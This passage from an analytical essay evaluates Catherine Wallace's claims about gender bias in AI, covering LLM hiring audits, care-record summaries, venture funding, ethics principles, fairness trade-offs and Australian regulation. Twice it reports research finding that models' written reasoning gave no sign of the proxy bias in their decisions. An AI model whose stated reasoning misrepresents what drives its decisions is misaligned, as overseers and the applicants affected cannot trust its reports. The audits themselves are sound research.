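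*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) avoided this problem by showing models one applicant at a time and asking whether to offer a phone interview. It tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants who were identical except for having a typically Black or typically white name, and 13 of the models on 48,048 pairs of men and women.

The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants and men 1.92 points more often than women. An earlier experiment with real employers found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white applicants. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white applicants or men. Ten of the twelve newer models in the gender test favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

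Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in developers' further training explain the reversal, though they did not test this and had only one older model for comparison. If they are right, Wallace's argument describes the 2023 model well but does not account for how far developers can counteract the data. Favouring women is also a bias, and an employer who used one of these models would treat many men unfairly.

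Other audits have found the same preference for women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a Japanese study of five models, women's CVs scored slightly higher than identical CVs from men. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 per cent, always in favour of Black and female candidates. After the researchers removed names from CVs, the models still used college ties as a proxy. They treated members of a historically Black college's alumni group differently from members of a mostly white college's, and their written reasoning gave no sign of this.

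The preference for women is not universal. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Women's scores fell when the job advertisement used assertive language associated with men, and non-white candidates' scores fell when it used coded language that hinted at exclusion. The main cause was a label identifying the candidate's group, which an employer could leave out.

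These tests all used general-purpose models, and commercial hiring software may behave differently. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a large supplier of such software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the claims are true.

### Summaries of care records

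The other field Wallace mentions is health, where the evidence of harm to women is stronger. According to the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. Some of these studies tested models that are now old, and researchers who find no bias may be less likely to publish.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used a London council's real records of 617 older people. He made a second version of each record, changing only the person's sex, and had four models summarise both versions. Two of the models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, were from 2024.

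Gemma's summaries of the men's versions contained 5 per cent more words about physical health and 8 per cent more about mental health. The word "complex", often describing a medical history, appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man had been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had suffered "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men and found that it had mostly left out details about the women.

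Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any of Rickman's measures. Both models had learned from huge collections of human writing, so a biased outcome was not inevitable. A council could avoid this bias by testing models before choosing one. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman could receive less help if a summary plays down her illnesses. Rickman did not test whether social workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries.

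## What she proposes

Wallace wants more women and other under-represented people to work on AI, more investment in companies led by women, a different kind of leader, and rules that make organisations answer for their systems. The best evidence supports only a small part of this programme, which is testing systems separately on each group and publishing the results. Nobody appears to have shown that changing who builds AI makes it less biased, and research gives only limited support to her claim that women bring better values to the field.

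### Women at the table

In her 2022 interview with Foyster, Wallace proposed three jobs for women. Women designing systems would address builder bias, and women checking data sets would address data bias. Women monitoring the results for harm can catch biased outcomes from either cause.

Some of the best evidence about design comes from medicine. In a 2021 study of more than 400,000 US biomedical patents, Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson found that all-female teams of inventors were 35 per cent more likely than all-male teams to work on women's health. This suggests that women choose different problems to work on, but not that they would write a fairer lending formula. The experiment with 400 engineers found no evidence that women's code was less biased.

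The evidence for monitoring comes from AI itself. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. It misclassified no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 18 to 30 percentage points.

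Buolamwini, who is Black, began this line of research after face-detection software failed to detect her own face, which is what Wallace would predict. But anyone can run such a test once it exists. A company with few women on its staff could get much of the benefit by always checking its results for men and women separately.

Wallace also encourages women to take up careers in science and technology. Thomas Breda and colleagues ran a randomised trial in French schools, in which women with scientific careers visited classes for an hour. High-achieving girls in their final year became more likely to choose selective, male-dominated science degrees. Even a successful programme is slow, because a girl who is 14 now will probably not start work as an engineer until about 2034.

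In 2019 she offered a quicker answer, telling Westpac that hiring women engineers wasn't always easy but "wasn't impossible", and that a company that could not find any should include people "from diverse genders" and men from minority groups. Such a team may notice more problems than a uniform one, but a man from an ethnic minority has no special reason to notice that a product fails women.

At Flamingo, Wallace deliberately recruited autistic people. She told Speakers Corner that one job advertisement asked whether applicants had locked themselves in their rooms as teenagers and played on the computer all the time. Her staff learned how to make the workplace safe for autistic colleagues. Sallai and Hill (2025), in *auticon*, describe the advantages of a similar policy at a company that employs autistic technology consultants, but they studied only that employer and did not test whether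 its software is less biased.

Doctors diagnose autism in roughly three times as many males as females, and the teenager in the advertisement sounds a lot like the young male coder Wallace complains about. Recruiting this way could bring more autistic people onto a team but also make it more male.

### Money for women founders

Funding affects builder bias indirectly, because investors help decide which founders get to build AI. Wallace's figure of about 2 per cent for women's share of venture capital is still roughly right for companies founded only by women. Women's Agenda's *Lack of progress for women startup founders, 2025 report shows* gives 2 per cent for all-female teams in Australia. Inversor Latam's *Las mujeres emprendedoras solo reciben el 2.3% del capital de riesgo global* (2026) puts women entrepreneurs' share worldwide at 2.3 per cent.

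But Wallace told The Brilliant that the figure covered "women-led businesses", a broader group. Walker (2024) points out in *21 Percent of Early VC Capital Goes to Teams With Women Founders* that the figure leaves out every company founded by men and women together. Including them raises the share to about 21 per cent. In Australia, the share was 24 per cent in 2025.

A few huge deals dominate the broader figure. Lazarus (2026) reports in *Venture dollars to female founders doubled to a record $73 billion* that American companies with at least one woman founder raised a record $73.6 billion in 2025. Refresh Miami's *Female funding sets record nationally but there's more to this story* puts their share at 27.7 per cent of all US venture capital, up from 19.9 per cent in 2024. More than $30 billion of the total went to two AI companies, Anthropic and Scale AI, and Scale AI's woman co-founder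 had left in 2018. Without those two companies, the total would be under $44 billion, slightly less than in 2023. The number of deals fell for the fourth year running.

Women are about 30 per cent of startup founders but only 10 to 15 per cent of those who get venture capital or private equity, according to Hebert (2023), in *Gender Stereotypes and Entrepreneur Financing*. On those figures, a female founder is between a quarter and two fifths as likely as a male founder to get this funding. Hebert notes that the difference could come from choices made before or during the creation of the company, as well as from investor bias. Women founding AI companies may face an extra obstacle, since Stockholm School of Economics' *Investors penalize female founders who don’t “fit” male industries* reports that women raise significantly more when they cater to female-dominated industries.

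Wallace suggests that when a woman pitches, there should be a woman among the investors to "amplify" what she says. This assumes the female investor has some influence. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Women are being promoted at top VC firms without real authority*, reports that women held 18.8 per cent of partner roles in 2025 but led only 12.6 per cent of deals. At firms managing more than $1 billion, a quarter of women partners had advisory or non-voting roles, compared with 14.8 per cent of men.

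Support from a woman investor can even hurt a woman founder's prospects. Snellman and Solal (2023), in *Does Investor Gender Matter for the Success of Female Entrepreneurs?*, found that women founders whose backers were women were half as likely to raise money later as those whose backers were men. Men's companies showed no such difference. In an experiment, people gave lower ratings to pitches by women with female backers because they thought these founders less competent. Wallace's suggestion is about speaking up in a meeting, not investing, so the same penalty may not apply.

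Her other suggestion, pitch training, has better support. In *Training Aspiring Entrepreneurs to Pitch Experienced Investors*, Clingingsmith and Shane (2017) randomly assigned entrants in four pitch competitions to training or no training. Training increased entrants' use of recommended elements by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move an entrant from the 50th percentile to the 63rd. They conclude that training helps founders whose businesses are commercially viable, but their trial was not specifically about women.

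In 2018, Dana Kanze and colleagues found that investors tended to ask men how they would succeed and women how they would avoid failure. Founders who answered a question about risk by talking about growth raised more money. Teaching women to do this would be a more specific use of training, but it wouldn't change the investors' habits.

### What became of Boab AI

As chair of Boab AI, Wallace had a chance to direct money herself. She told The Brilliant that she wanted to reach Indigenous, disabled and refugee founders, as well as the "nerdy, transgender kid" who builds amazing technology alone and doubts anyone would invest.

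The Victorian government put in $1.5 million and private investors $8 million, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Backing Victoria As A Leading AI Technology Destination* (2021). The plan was to support 32 companies over four years. Heles reported in *Artesian activates $79m fund* that Boab's larger A$100 million fund still had to be raised at the launch.

The programme's design did not fit Wallace's aim very well. LaunchVic's *Boab AI* describes a six-month course for AI companies "with existing revenue and traction". A teenager with a clever prototype has neither, and founders whom investors have overlooked are less likely to have them. Boab was still active around November 2023, when DIF, a Victorian government site, interviewed its head of partnerships. Boab does not seem to have published a final account of how many companies it supported, who founded them or whether it raised the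 A$100 million, so there is no way to tell whether Wallace changed "what an AI entrepreneur looks like".

### Empathy, collaboration and moral courage

Wallace said in 2025 that women bring "empathy, collaboration, and moral courage" to AI. This is a claim about character, and the argument for varied teams does not depend on it. A woman may notice that a health app ignores pregnancy because she has been pregnant, even if she is no kinder than her male colleagues. An all-female team should be best if women have better values, but it would benefit from hiring a man if variety is what helps.

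Psychologists have found some, mostly small, average differences between the sexes. In 2003, Alice Eagly and colleagues combined 45 studies of leadership style and found that women scored slightly higher on transformational leadership, which involves inspiring and mentoring staff. The gap was about a tenth of a standard deviation, so if you picked a female and a male leader at random, the woman would score higher about 53 per cent of the time. In 2011, Daniel Balliet and colleagues reviewed 50 years of experiments on cooperation and found essentially no overall difference between men and women.

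The most favourable evidence for Wallace comes from company boards. Renée Adams and Patricia Funk surveyed Swedish directors and found that the women cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the men did. The women were also slightly more willing to take risks, a trait Wallace may not want in the people in charge of AI.

One objection is that the claim is itself a stereotype. Applying it means judging individual women by a supposed group average, which Wallace objects to when a machine does it. An employer who hired women for their empathy would be using sex as a proxy for empathy. Such an employer might also steer women into ethics and staff welfare instead of engineering, and mark a woman down for being blunt.

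Wallace's best defence is that she doesn't treat these qualities as fixed or exclusively female. In the same Foyster interview, she calls for leaders in general to heal from trauma and connect with their communities, and says that psychedelics can help leaders develop empathy. On this reading, women have more of these qualities on average, and everybody can learn them. But then a company would do better to look for empathy in each candidate, and to teach it, than to infer it from the candidate's sex.

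### Eight principles

Wallace's rules for organisations apply whichever way the bias got in. Her 2019 list for Speakers Corner has eight principles, paraphrased here:

1. Do no harm: AI must not harm people, society or the environment.
2. Human-centred: developers must respect people's values and their freedom to decide for themselves.
3. Fairness: no individual should suffer discrimination by an AI.
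4. Privacy and security: AI must comply with the laws and rights that protect both.
5. Reliability and safety: AI must work reliably and safely.
6. Contestability: people who believe an AI has treated them unfairly can challenge it.
7. Transparency: the organisation and its supplier must explain how the AI made the decision.
8. Accountability: the organisation and its supplier must answer for the AI's decisions.

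These closely follow Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which the government published that same month. Wallace had advised the technology minister, Karen Andrews, on them without pay. The national list puts transparency before contestability, which is more logical because people can hardly challenge a decision they don't know about. Its fairness principle also covers communities and groups, not just individuals. That wording suits Wallace's argument better, since bias often shows only in the results for a whole group.

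### Why "free from bias" is hard to achieve

Fairness is the hardest of the eight to put into practice. Wallace told Westpac that companies should make sure their data are "free from bias". A company can correct errors and add data on people who were left out, but accurate data may still reflect an unequal world. Someone has to decide what a fair result would be.

In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. Because the women earn less on average, only 60 of them would repay, compared with 80 of the men. A program rates every applicant as a good or a poor risk, and the ratings are equally reliable for both sexes, in that 90 per cent of good risks and 40 per cent of poor risks would repay. The bank lends only to good risks.

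| | Good risks who repay | Good risks who default | Poor risks who would repay | Poor risks who would default | Reliable applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10% (8 of 80) |
| Women | 36 | 4 | 24 | 36 | 40% (24 of 60) |

The bank can fairly say that a rating means the same thing for men and women, but a reliable woman can still object, with reason, that the bank is four times as likely to turn her down as a reliable man. To cut her risk of refusal to 10 per cent, the bank would have to lend to 45 of the 60 women it rated as poor risks, and 27 of those 45 would default. Only 64 per cent of its female borrowers would then repay, compared with 90 per cent of the men.

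Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable unless both groups repay at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly. Even with cleaner data, the bank would still have to decide which measure to use. Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI* recommends "contextualising fairness", meaning that an organisation should work out what fairness requires in each case.

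### How a customer would complain

In UNSW Business School's podcast, Wallace explains the last few principles using the example of "Mrs. Wozniak", whose credit limit was a tenth of her husband's. The steps are easier to follow with an imaginary example, in which a bank allows $1,000 of credit for each year of credit history and a wife gets a limit of $2,000.

Contestability means that the customer can complain and that somebody at the bank has the power to change her limit. Transparency means that the bank must tell her a program made the decision and let people inspect how it works, which is why Wallace wants companies to replace "black box" AI with "white box" AI. Explainability requires an account of the customer's own result, which here is 2 years at $1,000 a year. Accountability means that if the bank has treated her unfairly, the bank and the software supplier both answer for it. Wallace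 thinks they would probably owe "some reparation".

The explanation is easy here because the formula uses one fact. Explaining a language model's decisions is much harder, and the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks showed that a model's written reasoning may contain no sign of the bias in its decisions.

Even a perfect explanation would tell the wife only the true reason for her own limit, not that the rule gives women lower limits on average. To find that out, somebody has to compare the limits of all the bank's male and female customers. The Wozniaks noticed a difference because a husband and wife can compare limits, but a single woman has no obvious person to compare with. Complaints are a good way to correct individual mistakes, but the bank or a regulator needs to run the comparison to find a proxy.

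### Boards, engineers and Timnit Gebru

Wallace does not want companies to leave AI ethics to their engineers. Engineers had told her that managers "pushed" responsibility for ethics down to them, and she called this dangerous because engineers are under pressure to finish code and ship products. In her experience, the more senior people are, the less they know about responsible AI. She recommends educating boards and executives, and giving data scientists a two-day course on handling data and testing for bias. Her own firm sold the board programmes, so she had a commercial interest in this advice.

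A little evidence supports her view of boards. *It's 2021. Do You Know What Your AI Is Doing?* (2021), a report on a survey for the software company FICO, found that 39 per cent of board members and 33 per cent of executive teams had an incomplete understanding of AI ethics. A course for directors may not reduce bias, since a general reminder about bias did little to reduce it in the experiment with engineers. But directors control budgets and deadlines, and they can refuse to release a product until somebody has tested it.

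Wallace also doubts that large technology companies will restrain themselves. Her example was Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. Google had asked her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google treated her message as a resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Wallace called her departure a "sacking" and told The Brilliant that big technology companies' business models are "not properly aligned with ethics", though she added that this did not make the companies unethical.

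One disputed departure is weak evidence about a whole industry, but it does expose a problem with Wallace's first remedy. Gebru had a seat at the table and more expertise on biased systems than almost anyone, and her managers could still overrule her.

### Principles and practice in Australian companies

IAG reported that the 2021 Responsible AI Index, from Ethical AI Advisory and the Gradient Institute, gave 416 organisations an average score of 62 out of 100. The latest full successor, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025*, gave 418 organisations an average of 43. The two scores are not directly comparable because the method has changed. On the current method, the average fell by one point from 2024. Wallace co-founded Fifth Quadrant and shares ownership of the index, so it is not an independent check on her work.

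The survey asked organisations which practices they had put in place:

| Practice | Share of organisations, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Use Australia's AI Ethics Principles | 46% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 41% |
| Have a formal process for challenging AI decisions | 36% |
| Chose fairness measures suited to the system's purpose | 34% |
| Hired a more diverse workforce | 26% |
| Assessed suppliers' claims about their AI | 21% |

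By the organisations' own account, the principles have spread further than the practices needed to apply them. Responsibility has also moved away from boards, contrary to Wallace's advice. Technical leaders drove AI strategy at 59 per cent of organisations, and boards did so at 5 per cent.

Nearly 250 organisations have since scored themselves with an online version of the index, averaging 44. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, fairness was their weakest area. Just over half had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, but only 21 per cent had a way to remedy harm that an AI system had caused to members of the public.

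### From guidelines to law

In 2019 Wallace described her principles as "guidelines and not regulations or laws. Yet." By the time of the UNSW podcast, she wanted a government with "stronger teeth" and argued that early regulation could give Australia a competitive advantage. In 2025 she told Foyster that she was working with lawmakers and Interpol towards stronger global rules, particularly to protect children.

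She exaggerated when she called AI "pretty much" unregulated. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984 covers lending, even when a bank lets software make the decision. But Australia has no law that requires organisations to test AI systems for bias before using them.

The government has moved towards such a law and then away from it. In September 2024 it published a voluntary standard with ten "guardrails", including one on contestability, and proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses. Fifth Quadrant reports that the Guidance for AI Adoption, a set of six recommended practices, replaced the voluntary guardrails in October 2025. In the National AI Plan that December, the government promised an AI Safety Institute and "robust legal, regulatory and ethical frameworks". The consultancy EY, which quotes that phrase, called the plan "more a letter of intent than a comprehensive strategy".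 The plan relied mainly on existing laws, and the compulsory guardrails do not appear to have become law since.

One binding rule, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, comes close to what Wallace asked for. From 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. A woman with a low credit limit could then find out that a program may have been involved in the decision, but the amendment does not entitle her to an explanation of her result.
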